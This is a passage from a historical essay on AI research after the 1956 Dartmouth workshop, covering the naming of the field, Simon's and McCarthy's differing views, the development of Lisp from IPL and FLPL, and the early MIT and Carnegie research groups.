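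Simon's autobiography covers the workshop in a few paragraphs, as one of several occasions on which he and Newell spread the news of LT. He gives the other participants some credit. He thought an early draft of an essay by Minsky, from late 1956, reflected "very well" the knowledge people had pooled at Dartmouth, and that the conversations about geometry had encouraged Gelernter and Rochester's work. He writes at greater length about what happened in September.

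### The symposium in September

That month the Institute of Radio Engineers (IRE) held a Symposium on Information Theory at MIT. By Simon's account, one session was to report the results of the Dartmouth workshop, and somebody proposed that McCarthy summarise all the work. Simon and Newell "dissented loudly". They argued with the chairman, Walter Rosenblith of MIT, on a long walk, and all agreed that Simon and Newell would present LT themselves and McCarthy would summarise the workshop.

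Simon gives two reasons for the protest. The first is that his and Newell's work was older than the workshop. This is true, and a summary by McCarthy could have made LT look like a product of Dartmouth. The second is that LT was "the only tangible (programmed) example" of artificial intelligence presented there. According to Moews and Shrager, McCorduck also describes LT as the only working, intelligent program at the workshop. Simon and McCorduck both overlook Samuel's checkers program. By September, however, the JOHNNIAC had produced at least one complete proof, so Newell and Simon had a stronger case than they would have had in June.

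McCarthy does not mention a quarrel in either of his recollections. He says only that the workshop focused engineers' attention on the subject at the September meeting. Grace Solomonoff gives a different account of how the programme took shape. McCarthy had wanted several speakers and papers from Dartmouth, including Ray Solomonoff's, but he missed a deadline, so only two of the papers reached the proceedings. One was Newell and Simon's on LT. In the other, Rochester and his colleagues described computer tests of Donald Hebb's theory that neurons form "cell assemblies", groups that come to act together. McCarthy gave his summary, but it was not printed. His notes for it are titled "Introduction to the Artificial Intelligence Problem". Ray Solomonoff handed out copies of his own paper.

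These two accounts can both be true, but the timing in Simon's is hard to explain. Newell remembered that Shannon had invited them to the symposium before the workshop began, in the same letter that praised More's work. Their paper came out in the IRE's *Transactions on Information Theory* in September, so they must have submitted it well before the meeting. The walk with Rosenblith is therefore very unlikely to have decided whether they had a place in the proceedings. It may have taken place earlier in the summer, or it may have settled only who would talk about LT in the Dartmouth session.

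Simon says that soon after LT began to work, almost everyone interested in intelligent computers knew what it could do. Newell remembered a flood of letters in 1956 and 1957, mostly from technical people he had never met, and said nothing he did afterwards drew such a response. The political scientist Harold Lasswell wrote to congratulate Simon on what looked to him like a real breakthrough.

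## Two names and two research groups after 1956

When McCarthy summarised the workshop at MIT in September 1956, his notes already had "artificial intelligence" in the title. Newell and Simon called much the same subject "complex information processing" and kept that name for some years.

### Where the names came from

McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" after being disappointed by a book. He and Shannon had invited researchers to write papers for a joint volume. Shannon did not want to seem arrogant and ruled out any title that suggested machine intelligence, so they called it *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and few dealt with making machines behave intelligently. For the summer project, he recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference*, he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". Newell told the Charles Babbage Institute that McCarthy made up the name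 partly out of frustration with Shannon and others, though Newell had no direct knowledge of this. Shannon signed the proposal, so he cannot have objected strongly to the name.

McCarthy sounded more casual in *Oral History of John McCarthy* (Nilsson, 2007), where he said, "I had to call it something." He vaguely remembered hearing the phrase before but could never trace it. He also conceded that *Automata Studies* included a famous early paper on automata by Stephen Kleene, so he "really didn't have any right to complain".

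Newell and Simon's name appeared in a RAND paper of May 1956, about eight months after the proposal. They chose it to refer to behaviour involving learning, problem solving and pattern recognition. The statistician Cosma Shalizi quoted their definition in April 2025, and the blog post *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* repeats it. The proposal by McCarthy and colleagues covered similar topics, but McCarthy's name referred to a goal that nobody had reached, whereas Newell and Simon could already write programs for the kind of process they had named.

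A history quoted in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* reports "no little disagreement" at Dartmouth over what to call the field, with cybernetics, automata studies and machine intelligence also in contention. Participants may have discussed the name, but McCarthy did not mention such a discussion in either of his written accounts of the workshop, and Newell and Simon attended for about a week at most.

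By 1958 Newell and Simon were also using the term "simulation of cognitive processes". The American Social Science Research Council had set up a committee on computer models of thinking, with Simon as a member. That summer he and Newell directed a training institute for the council at RAND, attended by seventeen psychologists and three sociologists. Their report on the institute, *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, defined "simulate" as getting a computer to accept the same inputs as a human subject in a laboratory and to produce approximately the same symbolic outputs.

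This requirement was stricter than McCarthy's. Hao Wang's fast mechanical theorem prover, for example, would have been a poor simulation of a student. McCarthy did not care whether a program resembled human thinking. When Nilsson spoke of using computers to "imitate" intelligence, McCarthy objected to the word. He wanted to make computers intelligent, and he saw intelligence as the ability to do certain things, whether a "human, or a Martian, or a mechanism" did them.

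### Simon's objection

Simon explained his objection to the name in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996), a book that began as lectures at MIT in the spring of 1968. He reported that his dictionary gave "sham", "spurious" and "trumped up" as synonyms of "artificial", and "genuine" and "honest" among its opposites. He asked readers to take the word neutrally, as meaning man-made.

In a footnote, Simon disclaimed responsibility for the phrase "artificial intelligence". He said his own group had preferred "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes". But he noted that the dictionary definitions of "simulate" included having the mere appearance of something "without the reality" and counterfeiting, so his group's second name, like McCarthy's, could suggest something fake. He expected "artificial intelligence" to stay, and thought it might be easier "to cleanse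 the phrase than to dispense with it". He predicted that people would eventually be so used to it that it would no longer attract "cheap rhetoric".

Simon objected only to the word "artificial", which he worried made machine thinking sound fake. On the same page, he distinguished artificial gems, such as coloured glass that looks like sapphire, from synthetic ones, such as a man-made stone chemically indistinguishable from sapphire. He did not apply this distinction to computers, but someone who believed that programs really think would presumably have found "synthetic intelligence" more accurate.

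He was also less hostile to the phrase than the disclaimer suggests. By his own account, the phrase led him to the word "artificial", which he built the whole book around.

Simon wrongly thought that someone had coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" "right on the Charles River, at MIT". McCarthy was at Dartmouth and spent the summer of the proposal at IBM in Poughkeepsie. Minsky was at Harvard, which is also on the Charles. McCarthy told Nilsson that he went to MIT to plan the workshop with Shannon, who had moved there, but Shannon signed the proposal from Bell Laboratories, so McCarthy was probably thinking of a later visit. Simon's mistake was an easy one to make, since by 1968 MIT had had an artificial intelligence project for ten years, and he hedged the claim with "I think". His book grew out of lectures at MIT, so he may also have been teasing his hosts.

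### How strong the dislike was

Doubt about whether machines could think does not explain the preference. In January 1956 Simon told his students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine, and the philosopher John Searle remembered him saying that existing computers could think in the same sense that people do.

Simon (1995), in *Artificial intelligence*, wrote that the Carnegie group "later accepted" the name because it had become the usual one among "both friends and foes". Newell wrote in 1984 that he liked it. Neither man seems to have campaigned against it.

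The group may have kept its own names partly because it had several kinds of work to describe. Simon lists three early goals of the field: programs that showed intelligence of any kind, such as LT; programs that solved problems as people do, such as the General Problem Solver; and programs that did useful work, such as one by Fred Tonge for balancing an assembly line. "Artificial intelligence" covered all three goals, while "simulation of cognitive processes" suited only the second. For the third, the group had "heuristic programming", which Newell explained as applying these methods to management problems, by analogy with linear programming. Newell (1983) recalls in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that people also used "heuristic programming" and "complex information processing" for the whole field for a while.

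McCarthy was sharper about the delay in *The Dartmouth Conference*, where he remarked that the organisations that held out longest against the name "also didn't contribute much to the subject". He had mentioned Newell and Simon's continued use of their own term in the previous sentence, so a reader could easily take this as aimed at Carnegie. If so, it was plainly unfair. Newell and Simon received the 1975 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, and the citation printed with Newell and Simon (1976) credits them with basic contributions to artificial intelligence, the psychology of human cognition and list processing. McCarthy himself had adopted list processing, and elsewhere in the same recollection he calls Newell the first computer-based AI professional.

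He may have had IBM in mind. He complains there that the company turned against AI in 1959 and stayed against it until about 1983, and he calls Gelernter's 1959 geometry program its best work in the field so far. But he didn't name an organisation, so the remark is hard to test.

### Whether the other name would have caused less hype

Some recent critics of the field wish that Newell and Simon's name for it, "complex information processing", had won. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked what the world would be like if people used that name instead of "AI". The linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a related criticism that does not depend on Newell and Simon's name. She regards "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term from its first use, and connects the "AI winters", when funding dried up, with earlier overpromising.

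Bender has a point about the first use of "artificial intelligence", because McCarthy and his colleagues put the phrase in the title of a funding proposal. But it was not very effective as marketing, since the foundation gave them half of what they asked for. McCarthy also said later that the name was meant to focus the participants' attention.

Mitchell's question is harder to answer. In *Does AI get more hype than it deserves?* (The Next Web, 2022), Rich Heimann replies that Newell and Simon were no more cautious than their colleagues, since they believed that thinking literally is information processing. This is a good reply to anyone who takes the Carnegie name as a sign of restraint, but it does not settle whether newspaper readers, who had never heard of Simon, would have expected less from a field with a duller name. They might well have, though newspapers could have quoted Simon's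 claims about thinking machines just as easily under either name.

### From IPL to Lisp

McCarthy took the idea of list processing from Newell and Simon at Dartmouth but did not adopt their language, IPL. In *History of Lisp* (1979), he says he felt little temptation to copy IPL because its form came from a loading program that happened to be available on the JOHNNIAC. He preferred Fortran, which let a programmer write something close to algebra. Stoyan writes in *Early LISP History (1956-1959)* that there were proposals to move IPL to the IBM 704 and use it for the geometry program, but that McCarthy persuaded IBM to extend Fortran instead.

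What attracted him was that functions can be nested. In the notation he later used, x + 3y + z becomes the list (PLUS X (TIMES 3 Y) Z). Two functions are enough to reach any part of it:

1. The function *car* gives the first item of a list, in this case PLUS.
2. The function *cdr* gives everything after the first item, in this case (X (TIMES 3 Y) Z).
3. If L is the whole list, then car(cdr(cdr(L))) gives (TIMES 3 Y), because taking *cdr* twice removes PLUS and X.

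The names *car* and *cdr* come from the IBM 704. Each word of its memory had an "address" part and a "decrement" part, and each part could hold the address of another word. *Car* stood for "contents of the address part of register", and *cdr* for "contents of the decrement part of register". McCarthy worked out on paper at Dartmouth the functions for taking lists apart, about a year before the 704 he would use was due to arrive at MIT.

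Gelernter and his colleague Carl Gerberich then built the Fortran List Processing Language (FLPL) at IBM. McCarthy had thought of *cons*, the operation that makes a new piece of list, as a command. Gelernter and Gerberich realized it should be a function that returns the new piece's location, so that a programmer could build a whole formula in one nested expression.

FLPL was good enough for the geometry program, but McCarthy found it too limited in the summer of 1958, when he tried to write a differentiation program at IBM. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives of its parts. A function that follows this rule has to call itself on each part, which Fortran did not allow.

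Such a program also has to choose between rules, for instance one for sums and another for products. McCarthy had already written a Fortran function for making choices, in connection with a chess program, but it computed both alternatives before picking one. That wastes time, and in a function that calls itself it can go on forever. He solved this with the conditional expression, which computes only the alternative it needs. The IBM group was satisfied with FLPL and thought these changes unnecessary. McCarthy began Lisp at MIT that autumn.

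| | IPL | FLPL | Lisp |
|---|---|---|---|
| First computer | JOHNNIAC | IBM 704 | IBM 704 |
| Form of a program | Low-level instructions | Fortran with added list functions | Nested functions and conditional expressions |
| Functions that call themselves | Possible, but the programmer had to manage the stored values | Not possible | Possible, with the stored values managed automatically |
| Reclaiming unused memory | By explicit instruction | By explicit instruction | Automatically, by garbage collection |

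The last two rows probably mattered more to programmers than the notation. IPL's users had to tell the machine when to discard a list. In Lisp, the program ran until it had no free memory, then found every list it could still reach and reclaimed the rest. McCarthy thought explicit erasure spoiled the mathematical neatness he wanted, but he still depended on the list processing that Newell, Shaw and Simon had worked out for LT.

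Work on IPL continued after Lisp began. In December 1958 Newell and Simon reported that their group was preparing a manual for using IPL on the IBM 650 and the 704. The two groups were therefore working on rival list-processing languages for the 704.

### The laboratory at MIT

McCarthy went to MIT in 1957 on a fellowship that John Kemeny, the head of mathematics at Dartmouth, arranged for him. He stayed on, and admitted to Nilsson that he had "double-crossed" Kemeny by not returning. In the spring of 1958, he and Minsky were talking in a corridor about wanting an AI project when Jerome Wiesner, who directed MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, came along and asked what they needed. McCarthy asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch for punching cards, and Wiesner suggested adding six graduate students.

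He had promised to support six mathematics students on a large contract from the armed services and did not know what to do with them. A couple of them worked on a Lisp compiler, and others wrote theses in pure mathematical logic. Nobody wrote a formal proposal. The project started that autumn, when McCarthy became an assistant professor in electrical engineering.

McCarthy credited the Dartmouth workshop with helping to win this support, since Wiesner received the idea enthusiastically "rather than with a blank stare". The workshop may have made the subject sound respectable, but Wiesner also had spare students and a flexible contract, which surely helped.

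Carnegie's funding was arranged differently but was equally comfortable, so the two groups had little reason to fight over money. Newell remembered a grant of about $40,000 from the Carnegie Foundation and an IBM 650 in the basement of the business school. RAND did the main computing. In the late 1950s Newell kept a Teletype in his Pittsburgh apartment and used it to work with Shaw for eight hours a day, over a line that cost RAND $800 a month. He could not recall ever having to ask whether there was money for something.

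### What each group wanted

Newell remembered that he, McCarthy and Minsky cooperated as well as competed, and the cooperation is easy to document. Minsky was on the staff of Newell and Simon's institute in Santa Monica in the summer of 1958, while McCarthy was at IBM, where he learned why he needed a new programming language. Newell said he knew every AI program written in those years, mostly from conferences and drafts that people sent one another. The competition could also be harmless. McCarthy told Nilsson that Samuel's checkers program and Newell and Simon's chess program both used some form of alpha-beta pruning, which McCarthy had recommended to Bernstein at Dartmouth. The computer scientist Donald Knuth later tried and failed to establish who had invented what.

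The two groups' aims differed more than their methods. Newell said that he and Simon "always have the psychology uppermost", while McCarthy's view was mathematical and technological. He immediately qualified the point about psychology, because the Carnegie business school was also full of practical management problems and Simon had worked on things like running a paint factory.

Minsky, McCarthy's partner at MIT, does not fit a simple contrast between psychologists at Carnegie and engineers at MIT. He had written his thesis on neural networks, and Newell thought Minsky had begun by wanting to understand the mind, an aim closer to psychology than to engineering. The interviewer, Arthur Norberg, objected that Minsky had told him he wanted to simulate intelligence and did not care whether the machine produced it the way a brain does. Newell accepted this but insisted that Minsky and McCarthy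 still looked at the subject very differently.

The contrast between McCarthy and Simon is better supported, as their uses of logic show. Newell and Simon used logic as a source of problems for LT to solve. McCarthy wanted machines to express their knowledge of the world in logic. In 1958 he proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would store facts as logical sentences and decide what to do by drawing conclusions from them.

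McCarthy (1982) was still discussing the 1958 proposal with Simon 24 years later. In a friendly letter, he agreed that thinking is not the same as formal logic, but defended the proposal because it aimed at generality. His example was a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat. A program written for the puzzle needs to know only how many people the boat holds. A program with common sense should also know that a boat can leak, or that one could sell it, hide in it or burn it for firewood, and should be able to use these facts in any problem about boats. McCarthy admitted that nobody had yet built such a store of knowledge, and Simon could reasonably have answered that LT and its successors were working programs.

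Newell thought the wider disagreement, between simulating people and analysing the task as an engineer would, lasted throughout the field's history. People on the engineering side liked to point out that nobody builds an aeroplane by copying how birds fly. In his account, the dispute never caused a crisis, but it probably made researchers understand one another's work less well. Newell warned that he was a partisan in some of this history, though he hardly took his own side here. He said that most supporters of simulation relied on casual observation of people, and that only a few examined experimental data.

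In the early 1960s, government money began to bring the groups closer. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the US Defense Department, opened an office for computing research in 1962 under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Newell was sure the agency had helped pull together the people who worked on symbolic programs. One of the areas Licklider wanted to support was "heuristic programming", and Newell was almost sure Licklider had taken the term from Carnegie.
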